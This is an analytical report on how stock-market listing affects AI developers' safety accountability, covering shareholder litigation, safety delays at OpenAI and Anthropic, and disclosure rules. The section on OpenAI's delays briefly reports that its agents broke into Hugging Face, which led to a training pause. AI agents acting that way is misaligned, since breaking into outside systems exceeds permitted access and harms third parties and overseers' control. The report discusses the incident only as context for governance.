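Most large investors own shares in hundreds of companies, so an AI accident could cost them more on their other shares than they earn from OpenAI. Suppose a pension fund has $10 billion in OpenAI and $990 billion in other companies. A rushed release raises OpenAI's shares by 10% but damages the rest of the economy enough to lower the others by 1%. The fund gains $1 billion on OpenAI and loses $9.9 billion on its other shares.

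James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that Meta's directors had breached their duties by pursuing the company's profits at the expense of the wider economy, which harmed diversified investors. The Court of Chancery dismissed his suit in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), holding that directors owe duties to stockholders as owners of that particular company, regardless of what else those stockholders own.

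At a PBC, the pension fund could also allege that the board had failed to weigh the harm to people outside the company, because its shares easily meet the $2 million minimum for such a suit. The board could probably defeat the suit by showing that it had considered that harm before deciding.

### What the suits punish

| Suit | Minimum holding | What decides it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
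| The halt gave up too much profit | $2 million of stock | Whether the directors had a conflict or acted absurdly | Dismissal |
| OpenAI lied about the launch | None, but the investor must have traded after the statement | What managers knew when they spoke | Dismissal if they were honest; a large settlement if they hid a failed test |
| The prospectus contained an error | None, but the shares must come from the offering | Whether the error was material | Strong if there was one |
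| Directors ignored safety warnings | None | Whether they acted in bad faith | Usually dismissal |
| A release hurt investors' other holdings | None in an ordinary company; $2 million in a PBC | Whether the board considered the harm | Dismissal |

A company therefore runs little legal risk by delaying a model and much more by misleading investors about it. The risk of staying silent falls somewhere in between. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't bring a Rule 10b-5(b) suit over pure silence, even about something the company had to disclose. They need a statement that the silence made misleading. Section 11, however, lets investors sue over required facts missing from the registration statement.

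Lawyers have a reason to discourage precise safety promises. Courts usually treat a phrase like "safety is our top priority" as too vague for investors to rely on, but a promise to run three named tests before every release is specific enough to be proved false. If OpenAI made that promise, skipped a test and then had an accident, investors would quote the promise in their complaint.

The discouragement has limits, though. Breaking a promise is not fraud if the company meant to keep it when it made it, and a company that changes its policy can announce the change. OpenAI also can't be vague about everything, because the safety clause is in its charter and California requires it to publish its framework for catastrophic risks. A plain warning in the prospectus that the SSC can halt any release, at any time, for reasons unrelated to profit would be most useful. Shareholders would then find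 it hard to claim in March that OpenAI had hidden the possibility from them.

Fraud suits are a poor way to enforce safety promises, however, because investors can recover only what they lost. If OpenAI skipped a promised test, launched on time and had no accident, its shareholders would have no losses to recover.

### Arbitration and the route through Texas

All these suits would be less of a threat if shareholders could not bring them as class actions. In the example, a person who bought $10,000 of OpenAI stock would lose $1,500, far less than an individual fraud case costs, so the claim is worth bringing only as part of a class action.

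For decades, the SEC's staff kept companies from going public with clauses that forced investors into private arbitration. Mondaq's *SEC Changes Course on Mandatory Issuer-Investor Arbitration Clauses* recounts that the investment firm Carlyle dropped such a clause from its planned offering in 2012, and that others later did the same. On September 17, 2025, the commissioners voted 3–1 to stop objecting, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Arbitration Clauses in Registration Statements* (2025). The SEC's *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers* (2025) concludes that federal securities law does not override the federal statute favoring arbitration. It cites Supreme Court decisions from the 1980s that enforced arbitration agreements between brokers and customers, and a 2013 decision that enforced an agreement even though an individual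 claim would cost more than it could recover. The SEC took no position on whether any particular clause is enforceable.

Delaware had amended its law shortly before. Companies incorporated there can't make losing shareholders pay the company's legal fees. The state's protections had covered claims about directors' duties, and the amendments extended them to a wider category of disputes over a company's internal affairs, according to McCarter & English's *Recent Amendments to the General Corporation Law of the State of Delaware*. The SEC's chairman and several academics read the change as a ban on compulsory arbitration of securities claims, but Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Has No Ban on Public Companies Mandating Arbitration* argues that the text does not ban it. Delaware's 2026 amendments dealt with three other sections and did not settle the question, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's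 *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). Even if there is a ban, a court might find that federal arbitration law overrides it.

SpaceX avoided the problem by incorporating in Texas. The law professor Mohsen Manesh explains in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that the company's bylaws send every shareholder dispute to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration if that court can't hear it. Only federal courts can hear Rule 10b-5 claims, so fraud suits should end up in arbitration. The bylaws also ban class actions in every forum. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) suggests this ban may matter more than the arbitration clause, but few courts have ruled on a class-action ban that is separate from an arbitration clause.

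A shareholder who wants to sue SpaceX's directors on the company's behalf must own 3% of its stock, the highest minimum that Texas allows. Manesh values that stake at roughly $37 billion. At a listed OpenAI worth $850 billion after the fall, the same rule would require $25.5 billion of stock, so hardly anyone but the Foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank could bring such a suit over ignored safety warnings.

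Lawyers in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* say SpaceX could face an unmanageable number of arbitrations if thousands of investors file separately. The bylaws try to prevent this by pausing all but the first claim when investors file more than three similar ones, but the first result does not bind the other investors. Lawyers expect someone to challenge the whole arrangement in court.

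Anthropic remained a Delaware corporation when it listed, so it could not use the Texas minimum, and its ability to require investors to arbitrate would depend on how the dispute over Delaware law is resolved. Neither company appears to have faced a shareholder suit since going public, though by early December Anthropic had been listed for only about two weeks.

Investors have asked OpenAI to stay in Delaware too. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026) reports that Kyle Seeley, who oversees relations with companies at New York State's pension fund, said avoiding Texas would address many of the concerns about the two AI offerings. A move would replace OpenAI Group's charter, so it would probably need the Foundation's written approval. The Foundation has good reason to refuse, because a class-action ban would do little to protect safety delays, which the law already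 tolerates, and would make it less risky for managers to mislead investors about a model's dangers.

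## How AI developers have handled safety delays, privately held and listed

The law rarely punishes a company for holding back a model, so developers mostly decide for themselves how long to wait. Their record so far is short. OpenAI has delayed models and paused training as a private company, and Anthropic announced a training delay 11 days after its shares began trading.

### OpenAI's delays as a private company

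Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, gave the fullest public account of the committee's work when he testified at the Musk trial. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee "sort of formally requested a delay" of models twice. It also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

The testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its powers. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. If each delay lasted a few days and OpenAI had not announced a launch date, managers had little reason to object. The lack of pushback would mean much more if a delay had wiped out a quarter's growth for OpenAI.

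After a listing, informal requests may be a greater concern than formal ones. Defying a formal request breaks OpenAI's contract with the Foundation, but a manager who wants to meet a launch date can press committee members to accept the data they already have without leaving a record.

OpenAI's largest known pause came in August 2026, a few weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Under its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, OpenAI should stop developing a model once it reaches "critical" ability in certain fields, including cyberattacks. OpenAI preliminarily found that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached that level. On August 18 it announced that it would slow its training while it adopted new safeguards.

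*AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and that some business customers lost access mid-task without warning. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, ten days after the announcement. The slowdown may have lasted longer elsewhere in the company. A commenter on the forum LessWrong put it at around six weeks over the autumn but gave no source.

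Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI some credit for the pause but objects to how it ended. OpenAI had promised to write down the safeguards for a critical model before it built one. By September it had classified Astra as critical and restarted the run, but the framework still contained none. OpenAI listed the precautions it was taking, such as isolated testing and extra monitoring, but outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with. OpenAI has said the SSC will oversee its investigation of the break-in. The public does not know whether the committee asked for the pause or approved the restart.

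Private investors do not seem to have minded the pause. In late September, about a month after the restart, OpenAI was asking them for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in the spring. It later had trouble filling the round, but none of the reports attributed this to the pause. The pause did not ruin the product either. Mowshowitz lists Astra's quality among the reasons that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter.

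### Anthropic's listing and its classes of shares

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above the $70 to $78 range it had announced eight days earlier, and sold 980 million shares instead of 825 million, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO on record. About $79 billion went to the company and $2 billion to its seven co-founders, who sold some of their own shares.

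At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, including shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. Counting only existing shares, it was worth about $1.1 trillion, judging by the share counts implied in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. They come with much less influence than that suggests, because Anthropic has three special classes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company formed by the co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which votes only on certain limited matters. None of the three has any claim on profits.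 (Anthropic's Class N shares, held mainly by business partners, have the same claim on profits as Class A but no votes.)

The Class F share works differently from the high-vote stock that most founders keep. High-vote shares lose weight as the company issues more ordinary ones, but the votes on the Class F share grow to match:

Class F votes = all other general votes × 50.1 ÷ 49.9

If the other shares have 10 billion votes, the founders' share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic doubled the other votes, the founders' votes would double too. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that the seven founders wanted this because they split their holding roughly evenly, so each owns a modest part of the company and would have had a limited say without extra votes once the public owned shares.

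The table compares Anthropic with OpenAI as it is now, using Not For Private Gain's estimate of the Foundation's stake.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The trust chooses a majority; stockholders elect the rest | The Foundation chooses all of them |
| What that body owns of the company | The trust's stock has no economic value | About 22% |
| General stockholder votes | Founders have 50.1% | Two-thirds can remove directors |
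| Special stock for employees | Votes on limited matters | None known |
| Who can overrule that body | Founders and employees together | Nobody, unless the Foundation agrees or a court orders it |
| Directors' duty on safety | Balance it with stockholders' financial interests | Consider only the mission |
| Power to halt a release | The trust can act by changing directors | The SSC can order a halt |

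Formally, OpenAI's charity is a stronger safeguard than Anthropic's trust, which has no equivalent of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. He expects Anthropic's founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay.

Anthropic's conduct since November is therefore mainly evidence of how founders act when they believe in caution and public shareholders can't outvote them. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, a director and one of the seven people behind the Class F share. Sam Altman has no comparable block of votes at OpenAI. If he opposed a delay, or if investors pressed him to oppose one, the delay would depend on the Foundation's directors.

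### The delay announced on November 30

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) called for laws to slow AI development and listed steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The company had recently decided to require better security and alignment before training its next generation of models, so it had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted this.

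According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Amodei also said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees from building models to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The company would also try waiting 14 days before using a much more capable model to help develop later ones.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay shortly after 9 a.m. in New York, before trading opened at 9:30, so the market's first response is fairly easy to see. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher. They kept rising and closed at $106.45, up 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

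Some reporters concluded that investors were rewarding caution. In *AI 개발 늦추겠다는데 주가는 폭등*, a South Korean news story with a headline expressing surprise that the shares soared on plans to slow down, Kim (2026) attributes the rise to Anthropic's emphasis on safety. The prices before and after that day make this explanation hard to accept without more evidence.

| Date | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
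| November 18 | $83.00 | Offer price |
| November 19 | $111.50 at the open, $97.17 at the close | First day of trading |
| November 23–27 | Low of $73.85 | Sell-off in technology shares, then a rebound |
| November 27 | About $91.88 at the close | Up 11% in a day |
| November 30 | $106.45 at the close | Training delay announced |
| December 3 | About $121 at the close | |
| December 4 | High of $124.17, then $114.44 by 9:47 a.m. | |

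### What one price move can show

Economists would first subtract the part of the rise that was unrelated to Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45% on November 30, which leaves about 14.4 percentage points. A volatile AI stock may normally move two or three times as much as the market, which would leave closer to 12 or 13 points.

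They would then ask whether a rise of that size was unusual for the stock. When Klick and Sitkoff studied the Hershey sale, they had a long record of Hershey's ordinary price movements. Anthropic had traded for only six days before the announcement, and its price had been volatile. The shares closed 13% below their opening price on the first day and rose 11% on the Friday before the essay. If the typical daily swing were 8%, a move would have to be nearly 16% for the usual statistical test to rule out chance, and this rise was smaller than that.

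The shares gained about $23.70 over Friday and Monday, but nearly two-fifths of that came before Amodei published the essay, so the essay could not have caused that part. The stock had just fallen far below its offer price, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), so part of Monday's gain may have been a continuation of Friday's recovery.

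Investors also had a more exciting reason to buy. Over the weekend, people in the industry had been saying that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. On Monday, Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, gives this as the main reason for the jump and doesn't mention the training delay.

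The shares opened about 7% higher, but that doesn't prove investors liked the delay, because the rumor may have raised the price by more than the delay lowered it. For example, a 10% gain from the rumor and a 3% loss from the delay would produce a rise of about 7%.

FinanzNachrichten's *Gerüchte um geknackte Verschlüsselung entkräftet* (2026) reports that by December 1, after Anthropic had presented new quantum algorithms, experts were saying that the fears of broken encryption were unfounded. The shares gained almost 14% more over the next three days. This is some evidence against the idea that the rumor caused most of the earlier rise, because if it had, the shares should have given much of that rise back.

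But by then investors had another reason to buy, because index funds would soon need the shares when Anthropic joined the Nasdaq-100. FinanzNachrichten's *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggests that this could push the price up further. Traders could have predicted Anthropic's entry from the published rules, so it shouldn't have moved the price much on any one day, though prices don't always adjust in advance.

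On December 4, Anthropic's shares reached a new high and then fell 7.8% from it within about 17 minutes of the opening bell, according to National Business Daily's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌* (2026). The newspaper gave no reason for the drop, which was slightly larger than the 7% jump at the open on November 30.

### Whether investors already knew

Part of the news was already public. On October 26, Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed a security-related pretraining delay of more than a month. Amodei's delay of at least six weeks applied to the next model and was partly meant to make its weights more secure.

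The two descriptions could easily refer to the same delay, but the prospectus was too vague for outsiders to be sure. If they do, everyone who bought shares in the offering could have read about the delay before paying $83. On November 30 they learned only that it would last until January, could last longer, and was also meant to improve alignment, which was far less new information than the headlines implied. If there were two delays, investors already knew that Anthropic was willing to delay training for security, so the second should have surprised them less than the first.

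Whether the prospectus described the same delay also affects what can be learned from the episode about listed companies. If it did, Anthropic had made the decision by late October, while it was still private. It then kept to that decision and explained it publicly after listing, which is a lesser achievement than deciding to wait when its shares were already trading.

Even without the rumor or the prospectus, the share price would have been a poor measure of how the delay affected Anthropic's value. If the delay pushed all of the company's future profits back by six weeks, then at a discount rate of 8% a year the company would be worth about 0.9% less, or $15 billion. That drop would be hard to detect in a stock that moves by 10% in a day.

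### Was the delay cheap?

In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, postponing Anthropic's large pretraining run delays dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research and development continues. Its staff can run smaller experiments and improve existing models, then begin the large run in January with better methods.

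The same group expects the 14-day waiting period to have a larger effect than a delayed training run, even though it sounds like a smaller sacrifice. A developer would face the wait again with every significantly better model, whereas a delayed training run happens once. The group expects that if Anthropic kept to the waiting period throughout the time when AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

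In the LessWrong comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. If so, the company was describing a natural gap in its schedule as a sacrifice. Another reader replied that a false announcement would be reckless, because an employee would probably expose it. That argument is stronger for a listed company, since investors who bought shares because of a false announcement could sue.

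Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Recent measurements give him some support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay would lose about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025.

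Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. Falling six weeks behind a competitor can lose a company customers even if it hardly changes when the world first gets a dangerous model, since someone else may build one anyway. The Futures Project's estimate is a reason to doubt that the delay improved safety much, but it doesn't show that the delay hurt Anthropic only a little. The transfer of more than 100 people, which will continue after January, could easily hurt the company more than the delay itself.

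Anthropic also had enough money to wait. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the offering, and the new shares brought in another $79 billion, so it did not need to please investors to pay its bills that winter. OpenAI was still looking for buyers to fill its autumn funding round. A company in that position would find the same six-week delay harder to explain to potential investors.

### The critics' view of Anthropic

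Anthropic had drawn criticism well before the listing. In February 2026, under what Voss describes as competitive pressure, the company weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on the safeguards that more capable models need. Over the following months, several well-known safety researchers broke with the company, and some argued that it had pushed the whole industry closer to AI systems that improve themselves.

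A few days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The organizers objected, among other things, that it had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety in September, spoke to them.

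The November delay partly addresses these criticisms. Mowshowitz had taken the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow the frontier by itself, but five weeks later the company announced a delay that no law or competitor had forced on it. He was not much reassured. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Lifland welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

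The critics' case is stronger on what developers promise than on what they do. A company that has dropped a rule requiring it to pause may still pause, but nobody can hold it to the old rule. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In May 2026 it published a second set of safety rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European law. According to Not For Private Gain, the new rules leave out the requirement to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level. The older framework remains in force, but SB 53 allows penalties only if OpenAI breaks the newer one.

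Both companies loosened their written rules while they were private, so public shareholders cannot have forced the changes. Competition is the more likely cause. Plans for a listing may have contributed, since a company that expects to sell shares has a reason to remove promises that could worry buyers, but no public evidence shows that either company acted for that reason.

### Whether a listed developer can wait

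Anthropic's delay supports, at most, the modest conclusion that a listed company can hold back its own progress for safety without investors punishing it at once, which some people fear is impossible. Anthropic told its shareholders that it was holding back and might continue past January, and its shares reached a new high within four days. Whatever caused the rise, the announcement did not make the shares collapse, and there are no reports of shareholders demanding that Amodei reverse the decision.

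However, Anthropic delayed the start of training, not the release of a finished product, so customers lost nothing they already had and analysts had no launch date to remove from their forecasts. A halt by OpenAI's SSC would more likely come at the end of development, when the company had spent the money and investors were counting on the revenue. OpenAI's August pause came later in a model's development than Anthropic's delay and apparently disrupted some customers, but OpenAI had no public share price by which to judge investors' reaction.

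In each of these cases, the people running the company seem to have agreed to wait. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay himself, and Kolter met no resistance when his committee asked for its two delays. So far there is no public example of a safety body at an AI developer, private or listed, making managers delay a model they were determined to release.

Anthropic will face a somewhat harder decision in January. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. He has not published the standard the company will use, so if training starts on time, outsiders will not know whether the safeguards were ready or Anthropic was unwilling to wait longer.

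## The arguments over whether listing makes AI developers more accountable

Supporters of listing think it makes AI developers more accountable because stock analysts can question their executives on earnings calls. If Anthropic starts its delayed training run in January, for example, analysts can ask Dario Amodei what has changed since November. He could avoid the question, but a false answer might lead to a lawsuit. Critics expect analysts to push for speed instead, by asking why the run didn't start sooner.

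Both could be right, because a company can be accountable to one group but not to another. It is accountable to people who can demand an explanation and penalize it if the explanation is bad. The table shows who could hold a listed OpenAI accountable, for what, and how.

| Who | What they can hold OpenAI to | What they can do | What a listing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Honest statements about the business | Sell, or sue for their losses | Class actions become practical |
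| The SEC | Honest and complete disclosure | Bring charges | It has regular reports to check |
| The Foundation | The mission | Halt a release or replace directors | Nothing in law |
| Two attorneys general | Charity law and the restructuring agreements | Go to court | They have more documents to read |
| People harmed by a model | Their injuries | Sue for damages | They can quote the company's filings |
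| Voters | Whatever the law requires | Elect lawmakers | More of them own the shares |

### The secrecy of very large private companies

For most of the 20th century, an American company that needed a lot of money had to sell shares to the public and publish its accounts in return. Elisabeth de Fontenay, a law professor at Duke, argues in *The Deregulation of Private Capital and the Decline of the Public Company* (2017) that Congress and the SEC undid this bargain by making it easy to raise money privately. She adds that private companies benefit from disclosure without providing it, since their investors use listed companies' accounts and share prices to value private ones.

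The Center for American Progress explains that an SEC exemption, Regulation D, lets companies raise unlimited sums from "accredited" investors, who often qualify by income or wealth. Until 2012, a company with 500 registered shareholders generally had to file public reports even if it had never held an IPO. The JOBS Act raised the limit to 2,000 shareholders (or 500 who are not accredited) and stopped counting most employees paid in shares.

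Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) write in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that the old rules forced Google and Facebook to go public, and that AI developers now avoid disclosure by raising money through special purpose vehicles, which pool many investors into one shareholder. The private market is large enough for OpenAI. Investors committed $122 billion to it in March, one and a half times what Anthropic raised in its IPO.

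Private companies also face less risk when they mislead investors. The SEC's main antifraud rule covers their shares, but Pollman explains in *Private Company Lies* (2021) that these companies have largely escaped class actions, the main way the rule is enforced. Their investors can't easily sue together because they buy at different times and on different information, and each may have to prove what the company told them. By the time a fraud comes out, the company may have no money left to pay them.

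Strauss and O'Reilly, who run the AI Disclosures Project, have made the fullest case for applying this reasoning to AI developers. In Tech Policy Press they call SEC reporting "one of the few proven, scalable checks on corporate behavior", because auditors, journalists and lawyers can work from what companies publish. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* cites Deutsche Bank researchers who expect listings to clarify how the developers make money. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity tax law, says it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

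In a June 2026 Asia Times article, the finance lecturer Marta Khomyn imagined hackers using leaked Anthropic code to break into government systems. She argued that if Anthropic were listed, its shares would fall and investors could sue it for failing to disclose the risk. She overstated how easy it would be to sue, since the Supreme Court has ruled out Rule 10b-5(b) suits over pure silence. Khomyn conceded that such suits protect the public only indirectly, and only from harms that lower the share price.

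Listed companies' disclosures about AI are a further reason for caution. Strauss and colleagues examined more than 7,800 Form 8-K filings that mention AI and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. The Conference Board (2025) reports that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but that these companies were mostly concerned about their own reputation, security and compliance. Strauss and colleagues also cite *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of annual reports from over 7,000 companies, as evidence that even large technology companies describe AI risks in boilerplate.

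Most of those companies use AI rather than develop it, so the findings are weak evidence of how OpenAI would write its prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus was far more specific. The Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *The LLM Public Offering* (2026) predicted that the first prospectus from a frontier developer would become a template for the others. SEC staff can now ask OpenAI why its draft discloses less than Anthropic's on a given subject. But the AI law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus for managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

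### Pressure for speed and caution about words

Albergotti (2026) recalls in *The real reason not to IPO* that OpenAI and Anthropic were once essentially research laboratories, without revenue models or Wall Street analysts. Fortune (2026) warned in January that shareholders' demand for quarterly results could complicate OpenAI's mission. A listing would add to this pressure, but OpenAI, while still private, lost most of the freedom Albergotti describes when it took investors' money and gave them revenue forecasts.

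Critics also worry that people at a listed company will say less. Fear of lawsuits over specific safety promises is one reason they might. Amodei's detailed essay of November 30 is some evidence that a listing does not silence executives, but a chief executive whose fellow founders hold most of the votes can take risks that an ordinary employee can't.

Employees of a listed company often know things that would move its share price, so the company has good reason to require its lawyers' approval for their blog posts and conference talks. A researcher who wanted to describe an alarming test result might have to wait until the company decided whether it was material to investors.

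Staff of listed companies have better legal protection in one respect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, a protection that staff at most private companies lack. It would not help a researcher who thought a model was dangerous but had no reason to think the company had misled investors. California's SB 53 covers some warnings about dangerous models, whether or not the developer is listed.

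It is unclear how these effects balance out. Google DeepMind and Meta would be useful comparisons because their researchers have worked for listed companies for years, but differences in candor could also come from each company's culture.

### When voters own the shares

Listing could also make governments less willing to restrain AI developers. Lee (2026), writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, notes that many American employers automatically enroll workers in retirement funds that follow the stock market. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500, nearly all of them connected to AI, make up about 40% of that index. Lee argues that a rule that hurt those companies would immediately reduce the savings of the people it was meant to protect, and that no senator wants to explain a 15% drop in constituents' retirement accounts. The rule's benefits, by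 contrast, would be spread out and slow to arrive.

Lee's argument is about companies that were already listed, but others extend it to the new offerings. Ali (2026), in *What happens when AI giants go public?*, points out that people will own AI shares through their pensions whether or not they choose to. Scherer (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street*, fears that Anthropic's listing leaves ordinary people more exposed to a crash.

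The size of the effect depends on how much of the company savers own. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500 would have to lose more than a third of their value to cut the value of a fund tracking that index by 15%. A fall in OpenAI's shares alone could do much less damage. If a new law halved OpenAI's value when it made up 1% of the Nasdaq-100, a saver with $100,000 in a fund tracking that index would lose $500. If OpenAI's weight rose to 5% after the lock-up, the loss would be $2,500. Savers in an S&P 500 fund would lose nothing directly until OpenAI joined that index.

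Lee's reasoning is therefore persuasive about laws that would affect the whole industry, but OpenAI's listing would only slightly increase how much retirement savings depend on the industry. Most retirement accounts already hold shares in Microsoft, which owns a large part of OpenAI.

California might have a stronger reason to hesitate. Its attorney general supervises the Foundation, and the state taxes employees' profits on their shares at rates of up to about 13%. If OpenAI employees in California made $10 billion in taxable gains, the state could collect up to $1.3 billion. The attorney general does not write the budget, but would know that a long court fight over a halted model could reduce the state's revenue.

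There are signs that governments will still act. On June 12, 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic disclosed that it was moving toward an IPO, the US government forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until July 1. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) presented the government's power to shut the company down as a risk for future investors. The episode only partly tests Lee's argument, because few voters owned Anthropic shares at the time. *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* (Bonifacic, 2026) interpreted the company's later IPO paperwork as showing justified worry about regulation, which suggests that Anthropic did not expect its new shareholders to protect it.

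Pension funds can also criticize the companies they will have to own. Liberman's *Pensions in Space* describes a joint letter from three of the largest US pension funds that seemed intended to prevent SpaceX's offering. But these funds have a duty to protect their members' retirement money, so they might not object to a profitable model that endangered other people.

### What listing would have revealed at Theranos and General Motors

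Theranos, a private blood-testing company, was valued at about $9 billion while it sold patients unreliable tests. Winship, a law professor who studies fraud at private companies, counts it among the private companies that had come to resemble public ones. The public learned of the problem in October 2015, when the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation that drew on accounts from former employees.

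A listing would probably have exposed Theranos earlier. According to the SEC, the company told investors that it would earn more than $100 million in 2014, when its revenue was a little over $100,000. A listed company would have had to publish audited figures by about March 2015, seven months before the *Journal*'s story. Doubters would also have had a reason to speak, because investors who suspect fraud at a listed company can bet against its shares and profit by publishing what they know. *Shorting the Next Theranos* recounts that Google's venture capital arm had declined to invest in Theranos, but that its head revealed this only after the story appeared.

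General Motors (GM) is a less encouraging case. By 2005, when GM was a listed company, some of its engineers knew that ignition switches in certain small cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM left the stock market during its 2009 bankruptcy and returned in November 2010 with one of the largest IPOs in history, but it did not begin recalling the cars until February 2014. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

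GM published quarterly reports for three years after its IPO, but the defect came to light largely through a lawsuit by the parents of Brooke Melton, a nurse who died in one of the cars. An engineer working for their lawyer took switches apart and found that GM had changed the design without changing the part number.

The SEC fined GM $1 million in 2017. It found that some employees knew of a safety problem by spring 2012, but the accountants who estimate recall costs did not hear of it until November 2013. Until then, investors could not learn of the problem from GM's filings because the people preparing them did not know about it.

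Two cases can't establish how often listing helps, but they differ in how much financial accounts could reveal. Theranos had almost no real business, so honest accounts would have exposed it. GM sold millions of working cars, and the defect barely affected its revenue until the recall. OpenAI has real customers and tens of billions of dollars in revenue, so a hidden flaw in one of its models would probably resemble GM's faulty switch. The public would be more likely to hear of it first from an employee, an injured person's lawyer or a safety regulator than from a quarterly report.

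### Reform proposals and their drawbacks

The most drastic proposal is to keep AI developers off the stock market for now. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) argues that a company that discloses a risk of catastrophe should not sell shares before a public authority can evaluate that risk or stop deployment. The principle is reasonable, but postponing the IPO would not stop OpenAI from releasing models. Unless the company ran short of money, it would continue the same work and disclose less than it would if it were listed.

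Strauss and colleagues instead want to reverse the 2012 changes so that large private companies have to report publicly. The public would get audited accounts without OpenAI having a share price that moves every minute. A threshold based on the number of shareholders is crude, though, because it does not measure how dangerous a company's products are. One based on revenue and computing power, as in SB 53, would fit AI developers better. More seriously, a company that already has to publish its accounts has less reason to stay private, so the reform might bring forward the listing it was meant to replace.

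On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Pollman mainly recommends that the SEC bring more fraud cases against private companies, which include OpenAI as it is now. She also suggests giving startup employees more information, and warns against discouraging investment in new businesses. To bring a fraud case, the SEC would need evidence of a misleading statement to investors, so a private company that kept quiet about a dangerous test might face little risk of one.

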